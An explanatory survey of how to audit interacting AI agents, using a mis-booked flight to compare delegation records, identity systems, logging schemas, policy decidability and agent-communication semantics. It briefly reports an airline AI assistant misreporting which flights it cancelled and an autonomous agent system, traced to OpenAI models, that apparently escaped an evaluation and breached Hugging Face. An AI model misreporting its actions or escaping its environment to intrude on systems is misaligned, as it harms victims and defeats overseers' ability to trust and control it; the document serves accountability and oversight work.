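# Shared vocabularies and common identity systems for auditing AI agents

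## What auditing interacting agents requires

An AI agent is software, usually built around a large language model, that chooses and carries out actions with some independence. People use agents to book travel, buy supplies and answer customers, and some companies have begun letting their agents deal with other companies' agents. Auditing these agents means working out from records what they did and who is responsible for it. One proposal for making this possible combines a common vocabulary with a common identity system. The vocabulary would let records from different companies describe the same action in the same way. The identity system would link each action to a particular agent and to the person or organisation that authorised it.

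*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives an example of the problem. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards and has not adopted this one. In the example, a user asks their agent to book a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The user receives a non-cancellable business-class ticket, wants a refund, and cannot tell which of the three agents is at fault.

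The mistake may not be apparent in any one party's log. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sketches a similar mishap inside a single company. A contractor asks a chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot sends the booking agent an accurate plain-text request that leaves out the departure airport and the cabin class. The booking agent assumes that the contractor, like most of its travellers, is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class fare from the wrong airport. Someone who read only one of the two logs would probably find nothing wrong.

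On 11 November 2026, United Airlines barred outside AI agents from making reservations for its customers, as Islands reported in *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents From Booking* (2026). United's stated reasons included customers sharing their account credentials with these tools and the risk of unintended purchases.

### The parties, their authority and the records

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, so the traveller is the principal of the first agent in the chain. The booking agency's agent is a sub-agent, meaning that another agent called it rather than a person. Kühlewind and Birkholz use the term for a position in the chain, so the same software would have been an ordinary agent if the traveller had written to it directly. It also matters for blame that the airline's agent handles the traveller's request but works for the airline, which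 may well earn more from a business-class seat.

Delegation is a grant of limited authority from a principal to an agent, or from one agent to another. The traveller might authorize the first agent to buy one economy ticket below a certain price, and each agent then passes some or all of that authority to the next. The delegation chain is the ordered series of these grants, from the traveller to the agent that finally acted.

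An agent identifier is a name for a particular agent, and it must specify whether it refers to the software product, one company's deployment of that product, or the single running copy (the instance) that handled a request. Thousands of travellers may use the same product on the same afternoon, so the product's name alone would be little help to a traveller who got the wrong ticket.

A trace records which computing steps caused which others. Here it would show that the traveller's message led to the call to the agency, which led to the call to the airline. It would not, by itself, establish that anyone had permission to make those calls.

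An ontology explicitly specifies the kinds of things in a domain, their relations and the constraints on them. An ontology for air travel would define fares, cabins and cancellation rules, and might require every seat on a ticket to have exactly one cabin class. Many logging schemes are much simpler. The looser term "event vocabulary" covers any agreed set of names and fields for recording actions, whether or not it is based on a full ontology.

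### What an outsider has to find out

To settle the refund, an outsider needs to know what happened at each step, which agent did it, for whom, and under what authority. The outsider also needs some reason to believe the records.

An audit log needs enough detail to reconstruct what happened. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that notes a database call but omits the query and the data returned, so nobody could reconstruct the call. For the flight, a line reading "ticket purchased" is also not enough. The useful details are the request as each agent received it, the fares on offer at the time, and the request as each agent passed it on.

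Reid and colleagues separate causal attribution, which identifies the agent that brought about an outcome, from principal attribution, which identifies the person or organisation that authorised it. An investigator might establish that the agency's agent picked the business fare but find no one at the agency who is accountable for that agent. Causal attribution can also fail, even when the records are complete. Sometimes several actions that were each reasonable together cause harm, so no single step is decisive and only the whole group of agents can be blamed.

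An audit should judge the agent's authority by the permission in force when it paid, because the traveller may have approved a higher price halfway through or withdrawn permission altogether. *SARC* (2026), a governance framework for systems of agents, also proposes recording which constraints applied to each action. An auditor could then tell whether the agency's agent ignored a rule against non-cancellable fares or never had one.

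An agent's own account of what it did may be wrong. *Delta’s AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* (View from the Wing, 2026) reports that Delta Air Lines' AI assistant told a passenger it had cancelled her outbound flight and that her return remained booked. Delta's refund confirmation listed both flights. This is one passenger's story on a travel blog, but an audit that relied on the assistant's messages alone would have wrongly concluded that she still had a flight home. Kühlewind and Birkholz assume that the agent is not trustworthy, so they want the service that receives its requests to keep its own record of each one as it arrived.

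### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish three words that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and assign responsibility for violations. A system has auditability if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for that purpose. Nian and colleagues break auditability into five conditions that roughly correspond to the questions above. Auditing means reconstructing behaviour from the evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. In the flight case, the traveller wants accountability, the three companies may or may not have built their systems to be auditable, and auditing starts when somebody disputes the ticket.

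Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which is close to true by definition given how they use the terms. In the everyday sense of "accountable", a company can be accountable without an audit if it accepts liability in advance. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes "liability firebreaks" for long delegation chains, points at which an agent must either assume full liability for everything downstream of it or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. If the booking agency had accepted liability on those terms, it would refund the traveller without an investigation. Most travellers would probably prefer that to an audit. But the agency would need records to recover its money from the airline whenever the airline's agent was at fault. The firebreak therefore shifts the need for evidence from the traveller to the agency, which is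 better placed to use it, and the proposal still calls for a permanent record of who delegated what to whom.

Auditing in this sense happens after the fact. Kühlewind and Birkholz call their use case "inherently post-hoc" and leave live enforcement out of scope, though they allow that the same records might support it. A live check could have refused every non-cancellable fare at the moment of payment, if someone had written that rule, and spared the traveller the dispute. Nian and colleagues agree that blocking matters a great deal, but argue that audits are still needed because people will want an explanation when the system blocks an action and a trace when it allows one. In practice, live checks and audits share machinery, because a checkpoint that inspects every action before it runs is also a convenient place to record it.

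Developers' monitoring dashboards are also insufficient for auditing. They can show prompts and tool calls in detail, which helps with debugging, while leaving out who approved an action, who called the agent, and whether anyone has altered the log since.

### Why neither half works alone

Suppose every agent in the flight chain has a unique identifier and signs its log entries, but each company logs in its own terms. The traveller's agent records a request for the "best fare", meaning the cheapest. In the agency's system, "best fare" means the most comfortable seat within budget. The airline records only an internal fare code. An investigator would know which agent wrote each entry but could not tell where the request for the cheapest fare was lost.

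Reid and colleagues list differences in how agents interpret shared terms among the main risks when agents work across organisations. Two agents can exchange a field called "deadline" or "authorised" and act on different operational meanings without any error appearing. A common message format does not solve this problem, because the agents can still disagree about what the fields mean.

Some disputes require a more detailed vocabulary than others. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) lists four requirements for reconstructing what an agent did under a given delegation, including a normalised set of action names. Without such a set, investigators need separate logic for every tool. The paper's compulsory minimum is four verbs: read, write, share and invoke. With these, a security team can largely establish which files an agent touched and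 whether it sent them outside the company. But the verbs alone would record the cheap ticket and the expensive one identically.

Now suppose the reverse, that the systems share a perfect vocabulary but the agent uses the traveller's login. Every log records the purchase of a non-cancellable business-class ticket at 14:05 and lists the traveller's account as the buyer, so the airline could reasonably reply that the traveller bought it. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) point out that an action taken this way looks exactly like the person's own action in every later log. They work for a company that builds agent controls and offer a design argument without measurements, but this point follows directly from how logins work.

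Giving an agent its own account helps only if the account can be traced to a person. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes calls that carry a valid credential and pass every formal check but can't be traced to a human principal. It rates these as more dangerous than calls with no credential because they look legitimate. It cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. The paper infers that, if the sample is representative, about three-quarters of deployments lack this accountability. That inference goes slightly too far, since an organisation that can't trace actions in every environment may still be able to in most of them.

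A log can identify every action and agent clearly without showing which actions belong to the same task. Mishra and Sharad imagine a single agent instance, working for a single user, that reads two documents, searches a chat channel, posts a draft summary there and writes a report, all within a short time. The log would be the same whether these five actions were one task, two tasks (one for the documents and one for the chat) or five separate tasks. The same problem can arise with the flight. If the traveller asked the same agent for a cheap holiday fare in the morning and a business-class work trip in the afternoon, the refund depends on which instruction the ticket belongs to.

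They also prove that, in general, if no field in the records encodes the delegation, two different assignments of actions to delegations can produce identical records, so later analysis cannot recover the right one. The proof depends on that condition, so the result does not apply to a log that carries a reliable delegation identifier. The identity system in the two-part proposal therefore has to record grants of authority as well as the names of agents.

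### Why agents are harder to audit than fixed software

An engineer can read the code of conventional software and list the calls it can make. An agent's model selects its actions and composes their parameters at run time, as Oswal and Cadeddu note. The same request can lead to different sequences of steps, including failed attempts and changes of plan. An auditor therefore has no expected sequence to compare the log with, which makes a missing entry much harder to notice.

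Agents also create other agents. A sub-agent may exist only for the length of one task, which is too short for any scheme that requires a person to register it first. Each handover can also lose information. An intermediate agent may summarise the task or drop part of it, so the word "cheap" may never have reached the airline. Summarising the results on the way back can lose information too. *SARC* warns that when a workflow condenses its workers' output into "the agent decided X", its log can be complete in form and still hide who acted for whom.

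Company boundaries make these problems worse because they split up the evidence. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual split. The victim of a harmful agent sees its actions and network traffic, while the company hosting the underlying model holds logs that lead to an account, and neither can link the actions to the account alone. The AI platform Hugging Face had this problem in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out an intrusion from end to end, but the company did not know whose system it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had separately noticed unusual activity in one of its evaluations, and the intrusion was traced to its models only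 when the two investigations were connected.

Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that human attackers leave investigators with the same split evidence, and they think existing methods are good enough for any single incident. They worry about volume, because each case needs its own investigation across several organisations and agents can generate incidents faster than people can investigate them. Shared vocabularies and identities would speed up cases like the flight, where three companies have a commercial reason to keep proper records and name their agents. They would have helped less in the Hugging Face case, since an agent that has broken out of its test environment has no particular reason to present a credential.

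## Vocabularies for recording events and actions

### From field names to an ontology

The simplest event vocabulary is a flat list of field names. The three companies in the flight case could agree that every log entry has a time, an agent, an action and a field for details. An investigator could then sort the entries from all three logs by time. But one company might write "purchase" in the action field where another writes "ticketing", and the details field could hold anything.

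A schema also specifies which fields are compulsory and what type of value each field takes, and it often gives a closed list of permitted values. For example, the Common Information Model (CIM) of Mishra and Sharad, the scheme with the four verbs, has seven compulsory fields: the time, an event identifier, a delegation identifier, the human principal, the agent, the tool and the action. Another sixteen are optional.

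An ontology also arranges its terms in classes. If "business fare" is a subclass of "fare", a search for fares will include business fares. Relations connect a ticket to its fare and to the purchase that produced it. The rule that each seat has one cabin class would let software reject a record that lists two. An ontology takes work to write and maintain, and the companies have to agree on much more than a list of names.

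An example in Mishra and Sharad's paper shows how the lack of a class structure can matter. An agent preparing a sales memo searches the customer database, and CIM records the action as "search". The paper's standard query for finding everything an agent touched returns only events whose action is "read", "write", "share" or "invoke", so it would miss the customer search. The documentation groups "search" under reading and discovery, but the record doesn't include that grouping. In an ontology, "search" could be a subclass of "read", and the query would return both. An analyst can also fix this by adding "search" to the query, which is easy for one verb but gets harder as each company adds its own.

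### The W3C provenance model

Provenance is information about the people, institutions, things and activities involved in producing something. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes many of the web's technical standards, has a general model for recording it called PROV. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three basic types:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects. It can be physical, digital or even imaginary, so a ticket, a message and a list of fares all count.
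- An activity occurs over a period of time and acts on entities, for example by using or generating them.
- An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, for an entity, or for what another agent does.

The term "agent" in PROV covers more than AI agents. The traveller and the airline are agents too, and the model has subtypes for people, organisations and software.

Seven core relations connect these types. Here is the flight booking in a shorthand version of PROV's notation, without the times:

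```
used(interpretRequest, travellerMessage)
wasGeneratedBy(messageToAgency, interpretRequest)
wasAssociatedWith(interpretRequest, travellersAgent)
actedOnBehalfOf(travellersAgent, traveller)

used(chooseFare, messageToAgency)
used(chooseFare, fareList)
wasGeneratedBy(messageToAirline, chooseFare)
wasAssociatedWith(chooseFare, agencysAgent)
actedOnBehalfOf(agencysAgent, agency)

used(issueTicket, messageToAirline)
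wasGeneratedBy(ticket, issueTicket)
wasAssociatedWith(issueTicket, airlinesAgent)
actedOnBehalfOf(airlinesAgent, airline)
```

The first line means that the activity of interpreting the request used the traveller's message. An auditor starts from the ticket and works backwards. The ticket came from the issuing activity, which used the message to the airline. That message came from the choice of fare, and so on back to the traveller. The messages are entities, so the auditor can compare them if the companies kept the text. If the message to the agency asks for a cheap fare and the message to the airline asks for business class, the instruction was lost when the agency's agent chose the fare.

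PROV leaves some of the harder questions to whoever writes the record, such as whether the fare list affected the choice. W3C calls it a derivation when one entity influences the creation of another, but warns that using one thing while producing another does not establish a derivation. Its example is a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. Similarly, the agency's agent may have read a fare list that included a cheap economy seat and ignored that seat. The record would show that the agent used the list, but somebody would still have to determine whether the list influenced the result, and PROV does not specify how.

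*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes whether evidence influenced a decision from whether it supports that decision. A tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. If the fare list wrongly showed business class as the cheapest option, the error would explain the purchase, but the traveller would still have grounds to complain.

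PROV's delegation relation is also loose. W3C defines delegation as assigning authority and responsibility for a specific activity, with the party being represented keeping some responsibility for the outcome. W3C intends the relation to cover both a contract and a favour, so the line stating that the agency's agent acted for the agency gives no spending limit or expiry date. PROV has a type for plans, meaning the steps an agent intended to take, and the traveller's instruction could go there. But W3C does not specify what a plan must contain, so it might hold only the words "cheap flight".

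The model comes in several forms, including a full ontology, PROV-O, and a separate set of validity constraints, according to an overview from Dublin Core, an organisation that works on metadata. Checking a record against the constraints can reveal some impossible histories. By W3C's definition, an entity does not exist until an activity has generated it, so a record in which the traveller used the ticket before the airline issued it must contain a mistake. PROV is deliberately not tied to any subject and has no terms for fares or language models. W3C expects others to add these through extensions.

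### Adding prompts, model calls and tool calls

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to AI agents by making an AI agent a subclass of PROV's agent. Each use of a tool is an activity associated with that agent, and each call to a language model is a separate activity. The model call uses a prompt and a model, recorded with its name, provider and settings, and generates a response attributed to the agent. If the tool relied on the model's response, another relation links the two activities. The same graph includes ordinary computing tasks and their data, so a user can query it to trace an agent's decision back to the data behind it and forward to whatever the decision affected.

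For the flight, this would let an investigator see the prompt that the agency's software assembled and the model's response, where plain PROV records only "choose fare". If the prompt was "find the best fare for this customer", without the word "cheap", the fault lies in how the agency wrote its prompts. If the prompt included "cheap" and the model picked business class anyway, the model failed to follow a clear instruction. The agency would probably be liable either way, but it would need to fix different things.

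Souza and colleagues built their system on Flowcept, an open-source tool for capturing provenance. A programmer adds a one-line marker to each tool, and a wrapper around the language model records the prompts and responses. They tried it on a workflow that imitates metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. After each layer, a physics model predicts the results of several possible settings and scores them, and an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o picks one. Each decision affects the next, so one error can spread through the rest of the print.

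The evaluation consisted of five example queries. One traced a decision back to the original sensor data, another retrieved the prompt and response behind a surprising decision, and a third followed an error to its source and then forward to the layers it affected. Souza and colleagues call this evaluation preliminary and don't report how often the queries return the right answer or how much recording slows the system. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development. The first version records only an agent's identifier and name, although the model allows more detail.

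This is decent evidence that the classes fit a real kind of workflow. It is weaker evidence that they would work in a dispute between companies, because the printer and the supercomputer belong to the same laboratory and nobody there had a reason to withhold a prompt. One query retrieves "the reasoning behind the decision" from the model's response, but the reasons the model wrote may differ from what determined its choice.

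### Schemas that operators use

Engineers and security teams mostly use simpler schemas, which developed separately. Wang and colleagues list a unified schema for agent traces as an open problem. They also point out that different research communities call a document retrieved by an agent "evidence", "context" or a "taint source" (a source of untrusted data).

OpenTelemetry is a widely used open-source framework for collecting measurements, logs and traces from running software. Its basic unit for tracing is the span, which records the start and end of one operation and usually links to the operation that called it. According to *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026), a press release from the foundation that hosts the project, developers downloaded OpenTelemetry's JavaScript package more than 1.36 billion times in twelve months. Those downloads cover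 all kinds of software, so they don't measure use of the project's newer conventions for generative AI.

These conventions standardise the names of spans and fields. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent, invoking a workflow and executing a tool. In the flight case, the traveller's agent would produce an invoke-agent span when it contacted the agency, and the agency's agent would produce an execute-tool span when it called its booking tool.

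OpenTelemetry still labels the conventions "Development", and they have changed often. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Release 1.37 renamed the field `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a query that uses one name misses records that use the other. The conventions then moved to their own repository, in release 1.42 according to TrueFoundry, which sells software for managing AI systems. OpenTelemetry tells developers whose software follows release 1.36 or earlier not to switch versions by default. This avoids breaking existing dashboards, but it also means that old and new names will coexist for some time, so an auditor needs to know which release each company was following.

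Adopting the conventions also takes engineering time, since somebody has to map each agent framework's operations onto them. OpenTelemetry's blog post *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (November 2026) describes an experiment in handing much of this work to a team of AI agents. The agents inspect a framework, propose a plan, write the code, and check the resulting telemetry with a tool called Weaver. Engineers review the plan and the code.

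Security teams have their own format, the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF). Amazon Web Services, Splunk and other companies launched it in 2022 to give logs from different security products a shared structure, and version 1.0 followed in 2023. OCSF divides events into categories and classes, and each class has numbered activities. A booking made through an airline's programming interface would have class 6003, "API Activity", and activity 1, "Create", which combine to give event type 600301. Mishra and Sharad, who work at Splunk, complain that OCSF treats delegation as an optional annotation.

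A third schema is for stopping actions before they happen. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAgentFlow*, convert every action that an agent is about to take into an "AgentEvent", which is a tuple of nine fields:

*e* = ⟨session, agent, channel, action type, target, payload, provenance, context, time⟩

An agent can add a calendar entry by typing on the screen, calling the calendar's programming interface, or using a tool call that a language model generates. All three become AgentEvents with the same fields, so an administrator can cover them with one rule. The provenance field mostly depends on what the checking system itself observed. If an agent merely claims that a phone number came from a public website, the system's automatic rules don't rely on that claim.

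Chen and colleagues' system made the right decision on 97.62% of 1,220 cases from a public benchmark. This result covers the whole system, including its rules and a language model that judges unclear cases, so it is hard to say how much the common record contributed. The tests also include little about shopping, as Chen and colleagues label only 8 of the 200 cases in their suite of threat scenarios as payment or purchase cases.

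CIM deliberately stores less than AgentEvent. Its first tier is the four verbs, and a deployment may add others such as "delete". The optional second tier records whether the action crossed the organisation's boundary, the class and sensitivity of the resource, and whether the other party was the user, a colleague or an outsider. The software assigns the verb from the name of the tool's operation, without reading the content. Operations named `get` or `download` become "read", `update` and `commit` become "write", and `addMember` becomes "share". This method takes little computation, gives repeatable results, and keeps the contents of documents out of the log.

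The schemas would record the flight purchase as follows.

| Schema | Main purpose | How the purchase appears | Where the fare conditions would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROV-AGENT | Tracing results to their causes | A tool execution that generated a ticket | In the data attached to the ticket |
| OpenTelemetry | Debugging and monitoring | An execute-tool span | In the tool call's details, if recorded |
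| OCSF | Security monitoring | API Activity: Create | In an extension or unmapped data |
| AgentEvent | Blocking unsafe actions | An API or tool call to the booking service | In the payload |
| CIM | Finding what an agent touched | A write | Nowhere, unless the deployment adds them |

### Why "write" is not enough

Suppose the agency's agent calls an operation named `updateBooking` to confirm a seat. CIM records a write. With the optional qualifiers, the record might also show that the resource was a booking, that the action crossed the company's boundary, that the data was confidential and that the other party was external. These values would all be the same for a refundable economy ticket and a non-cancellable business ticket. The booking reference would differ, and an auditor could look it up at the airline, but only if the airline cooperates and has kept the conditions as they were on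 the day of purchase.

More verbs would help only a little. "Purchase" is better than "write" because it distinguishes buying a ticket from correcting a passenger's name. But the traveller's complaint is about what the agent bought, so the missing terms are mostly nouns and their properties. The other schemas have the same gap, though it is smaller. An AgentEvent's payload may well include the fare conditions, but in the airline's own terms, which anyone writing a rule against non-cancellable fares would have to know.

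A travel ontology would need at least a class for fares, with a cabin, a price, a currency and cancellation terms. A yes-or-no field would not be enough for the cancellation terms, because some tickets can be cancelled for a fee, some until the day before departure, and some only in exchange for a voucher. Three companies filling in a field marked "refundable" would probably treat these cases differently. The ontology could build on industry formats that airlines already use to exchange fare conditions, such as the International Air Transport Association's New Distribution Capability.

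PROV has a convenient place for these terms, since an entity can carry extra attributes:

```
entity(ticket, [travel:cabin="business",
                travel:cancellation="none",
                travel:price="1840", travel:currency="EUR"])
```

The request needs them as well, because a computer cannot check whether a ticket is "cheap". If the traveller's agent had recorded its interpretation as "economy, at most 300 euros", an auditor could compare this directly with the ticket. The traveller could also have objected to it before anyone bought the ticket.

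The same argument applies in other fields, so a small common core for agents, times and actions, with a separate vocabulary for each industry, would be more practical than a single schema covering fares, prescriptions and bank transfers. An investigator could use the core to follow a booking from one company to the next, and the travel vocabulary to judge the booking.

### One missing field can make a rule undecidable

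Nian and colleagues consider "structural policies", which are rules that a machine can check, such as "this tool requires prior user approval". Checking a log against a rule returns comply, violate or undecidable. The result is undecidable when the log lacks the information needed to tell whether the rule was followed.

Let *F* be the set of fields that a rule requires, and let *R* be the set of fields that an auditor can recover from the log about all the steps that could bear on the rule, including any approval steps. Nian and colleagues define a rule as decidable only if *F* ⊆ *R*, meaning that every required field is in the log somewhere. It follows directly, as their proposition states, that a rule is undecidable if even one field in *F* is absent from all the relevant steps. Logging more bookings, for example, does not make a rule about cancellation terms decidable if the schema has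 no field for those terms.

Suppose the agency's log records the action, the agent, the price, the traveller's spending limit and any approval the traveller gave, but has no field for the cabin or the cancellation terms. The agency might want to check the following five rules.

| Rule | Required fields | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the booking agent may buy tickets | action, agent | Yes |
| No ticket may cost more than the traveller's limit | action, price, limit | Yes |
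| No non-cancellable fare without the traveller's approval | action, cancellation terms, approval | No |
| No non-cancellable fare above 100 euros | action, cancellation terms, price | No |
| No business-class seats | action, cabin | No |

Nian and colleagues call the share of decidable rules the Structural Policy Decidability Rate. Here it is 2/5. Adding a field for the cancellation terms raises it to 4/5, and also adding one for the cabin raises it to 1. So it makes sense to write the rules first and derive the schema from them, because otherwise the agency may find out during a dispute that it has been collecting the wrong fields for years.

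The definition is slightly too strict for conditional rules. If the log shows that the traveller approved the purchase, the third rule is satisfied whatever the cancellation terms were. A 60-euro ticket satisfies the fourth rule whether or not it was cancellable. Both cases count as undecidable under the definition because a required field is missing, although a person could easily settle them. The missing field matters only when there was no approval or the price was high. People are also most likely to dispute those bookings, so the practical lesson still holds.

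An auditor can sometimes recover a missing field from other information. For example, if the log includes the airline's fare code, and the airline's table of codes from that day still exists, the auditor can look up the cancellation terms. Nian and colleagues allow for such recovery, but only where the field left some trace in the surviving record.

A log with every field can still lead to a wrong verdict, because a field can contain a wrong value and an approval may belong to a different purchase. Many of the rules people care about are also not structural. Nian and colleagues give the example of a rule against disclosing information that could identify a customer, and they leave open which rules of this kind a machine could decide. An instruction like "book something cheap" raises a similar problem until somebody defines "cheap" as a number.

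### The healthcare precedent

Hospitals have long needed to know who looked at which record, and healthcare has a standard vocabulary for this. HL7, a standards organisation, publishes Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a format for exchanging health data. FHIR's AuditEvent record type is for security logs and grew out of earlier audit formats for medical systems, including one that the IETF published in 2004.

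An AuditEvent records the kind of event, when it occurred and whether it succeeded. It lists the people and systems that took part and marks which of them made the request. It identifies the system that reported the event and the data involved, such as a patient's file. Its basic actions are create, read, update, delete and execute, a list about as short as CIM's.

The medical detail comes from separate lists of codes. A doctor who opens a file to treat a patient and a clerk who opens it to prepare a bill both perform a "read". The record can also carry a code for the purpose of use, such as treatment, payment, research or emergency treatment. An auditor can then check a rule such as "billing staff may open files only for payment", which would be impossible with the verb alone. A flight vocabulary could work the same way, with a general action and a travel code for the type of fare. FHIR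 also has a separate record type for provenance, which draws on W3C's PROV and describes how a piece of data was produced.

The technical rules for Switzerland's national electronic patient record include a national version of AuditEvent, which lets patients see who has accessed their documents. It adds Swiss codes for events such as opening a document or changing who has permission to see it. Few Swiss residents had opened such a record by 2025, so this is better evidence that organisations can agree on a detailed audit vocabulary than that the vocabulary works well at scale. Hospitals also had a reason to keep these logs that is missing in the flight case, because privacy law already required them to control access to patients' files.

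## Keeping meanings checkable and translating between vocabularies

A shared vocabulary helps an auditor only if someone can tell when an agent has misused a term. Researchers faced this problem in the 1990s when they designed the first common languages for software agents.

### Messages defined by the sender's beliefs

The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) came out of research that DARPA, the US military's research agency, backed from the late 1980s. A KQML message pairs an act, such as telling or asking, with some content, so one agent might "tell" another that it is raining. Projects developed their own dialects, and many agents used "tell" for almost everything. By the late 1990s, agents from different vendors still could not communicate with each other.

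The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in Switzerland in 1996, designed its own Agent Communication Language (ACL) and gave each type of message a formal meaning. FIPA (2002) lists 22 types, including "inform", "request", "propose" and "refuse". When agent *i* informs agent *j* of a statement φ, the definition is roughly:

```
inform(i, j, φ)
  precondition:     B_i φ  and  not B_i (Bif_j φ or Uif_j φ)
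  intended effect:  B_j φ
```

Here B_i φ means that *i* believes φ. Bif_j φ means that *j* already believes φ or its opposite, and Uif_j φ means that *j* leans one way without being sure. So the sender must believe the statement, want the receiver to believe it too, and not think the receiver already has a view. Whether the receiver then believes the statement depends on how much it trusts the sender.

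Suppose the airline's agent informs the agency's agent that no economy seats are left, but the seat records show twelve were. The false statement doesn't prove that the agent broke FIPA's rule, because it may have read an out-of-date seat count and believed it. To find a violation, an auditor would have to know what the agent believed when it sent the message.

The definition also excludes some ordinary business. A seller often repeats the agreed price to close a deal, but under FIPA's rule it can't "inform" a buyer of something it thinks the buyer already knows. "Confirm" doesn't fit either, because FIPA reserves it for a receiver who is uncertain. The specification also doesn't cover agents that have a reason to be insincere, such as protecting confidential information. An airline's agent selling seats to a competitor's customers will often have such a reason.

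Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, argued, as he had the year before, that FIPA's definition of "inform" is in effect a specification for the sending program, so checking compliance means proving that the program meets it. But nobody knew how to work out which beliefs and intentions, in FIPA's sense, an arbitrary program has, so no test could disprove a claim that an agent complied.

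Wooldridge proposed replacing belief with a concept of knowledge from theoretical computer science. A program "knows" φ if φ is true in every situation consistent with the program's current internal state. This definition is precise for any program, so in principle someone can prove that an agent sends "inform" messages only about things it knows. Wooldridge offered his small language as a proof of concept, and it makes verification possible for someone who has the code. The traveller and the agency don't have the airline's code, though, and even with it, such a proof would be extremely hard for an agent built on a large language model.

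### Messages defined by public commitments

In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh rejected definitions of messages based on beliefs and intentions because there is no uniform way to determine these for agents that different people have built in different ways. He instead defined a message by what it publicly commits the sender to. Auctions already work this way, since a winning bidder owes the price even if they never meant to pay.

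Chopra, Artikis and colleagues (2011), in *Research Directions in Agent Communication*, describe a commitment as a relation between a debtor, who owes something, and a creditor, to whom it is owed. The debtor commits to bring about a result if a condition becomes true. This can be written as

C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

In the flight case, the agency's agent might accept the traveller's request on these terms:

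C(agency, traveller, traveller authorises payment, agency books an economy seat for at most 300 euros by 18:00)

The airline's quote creates a separate commitment:

C(airline, agency, agency pays 1,840 euros by 15:00, airline issues a business-class ticket by 16:00)

An auditor can follow both through the records.

| Time | Recorded event | Agency's commitment to the traveller | Airline's commitment to the agency |
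|---|---|---|---|
| 13:50 | Agency's agent accepts the request | Created | None yet |
| 13:52 | Traveller's agent authorises payment | Condition met, now due | None yet |
| 14:01 | Airline's agent quotes the business fare | Due | Created |
| 14:04 | Agency pays 1,840 euros | Due | Condition met, now due |
| 14:05 | Airline issues the business ticket | Due | Kept |
| 18:00 | Deadline passes with no economy booking | Broken | Kept |

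The airline delivered what it had quoted, but the agency did not. The auditor can determine this without knowing what any of the agents believed or seeing their prompts.

If the traveller had never authorised payment, the agency's commitment would have lapsed without anyone breaking it. The traveller could also have released the agency, or the agency could have passed the duty to another agency, if the agreed rules allowed this.

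The last row of the table depends on something that did not happen, which is hard to prove. The traveller cannot show that no economy booking exists anywhere in the agency's systems. It makes sense to put the burden of proof on the debtor, here the agency, because it could easily produce the booking if it had made one.

Message delays can also make the parties disagree about what they owe each other. If the airline withdraws its quote at 14:03 and the agency pays at 14:04, before the withdrawal arrives, the agency will think the airline owes it a ticket and the airline will disagree. Chopra and colleagues point out that each party sees only its own messages and that no global record of the conversation exists. The parties therefore need to agree in advance on a rule, such as "a withdrawal counts only once the other side has received it".

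*Research Directions in Agent Communication* collects position statements by nine researchers, who agreed that FIPA's definitions were unsuitable for open systems and that commitments were an important part of any replacement. They disagreed about how much commitments could do. Dignum argued that commitments only move the problem, because nothing in the definition makes an agent honour them. Chopra replied that commitments exist to establish whether an agent complied, and that what happens to agents that don't comply is a separate question. For auditing, Chopra's answer seems right, because a commitment is like a contract, which doesn't enforce itself but which a court has to be able to read before it can enforce it.

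Bentahar's objection is harder to answer. An agent can meet every commitment by unauthorised means, or while breaking a rule it never agreed to. The agency's agent could book the right economy seat but pay with another customer's card. So an audit has to check permissions as well as commitments.

Jones and Artikis doubted that commitments could explain statements of fact. An agent that says "No economy seats are left" isn't promising to do anything. Singh answered that there is a different sort of commitment, in which the speaker vouches for the truth of a claim. If the statement about the seats is false, the airline is therefore answerable for it, whether its agent lied or read old data. I expect most travellers would find this fairer than a rule that excuses any agent whose beliefs are confused enough.

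### What became of FIPA

Jones and Artikis recall that in about 2001 or 2002 FIPA asked for proposals based on publicly accessible facts instead of mental states. Jones and Colombetti both responded, and some leading members of FIPA were enthusiastic, but FIPA kept its mental-state approach and made it a standard in December 2002. FIPA became a standards committee of the IEEE Computer Society in June 2005. Huget (2012), in *FIPA wants you!*, was still appealing on a mailing list for new members to help turn its specifications into IEEE standards, which he called a significant effort.

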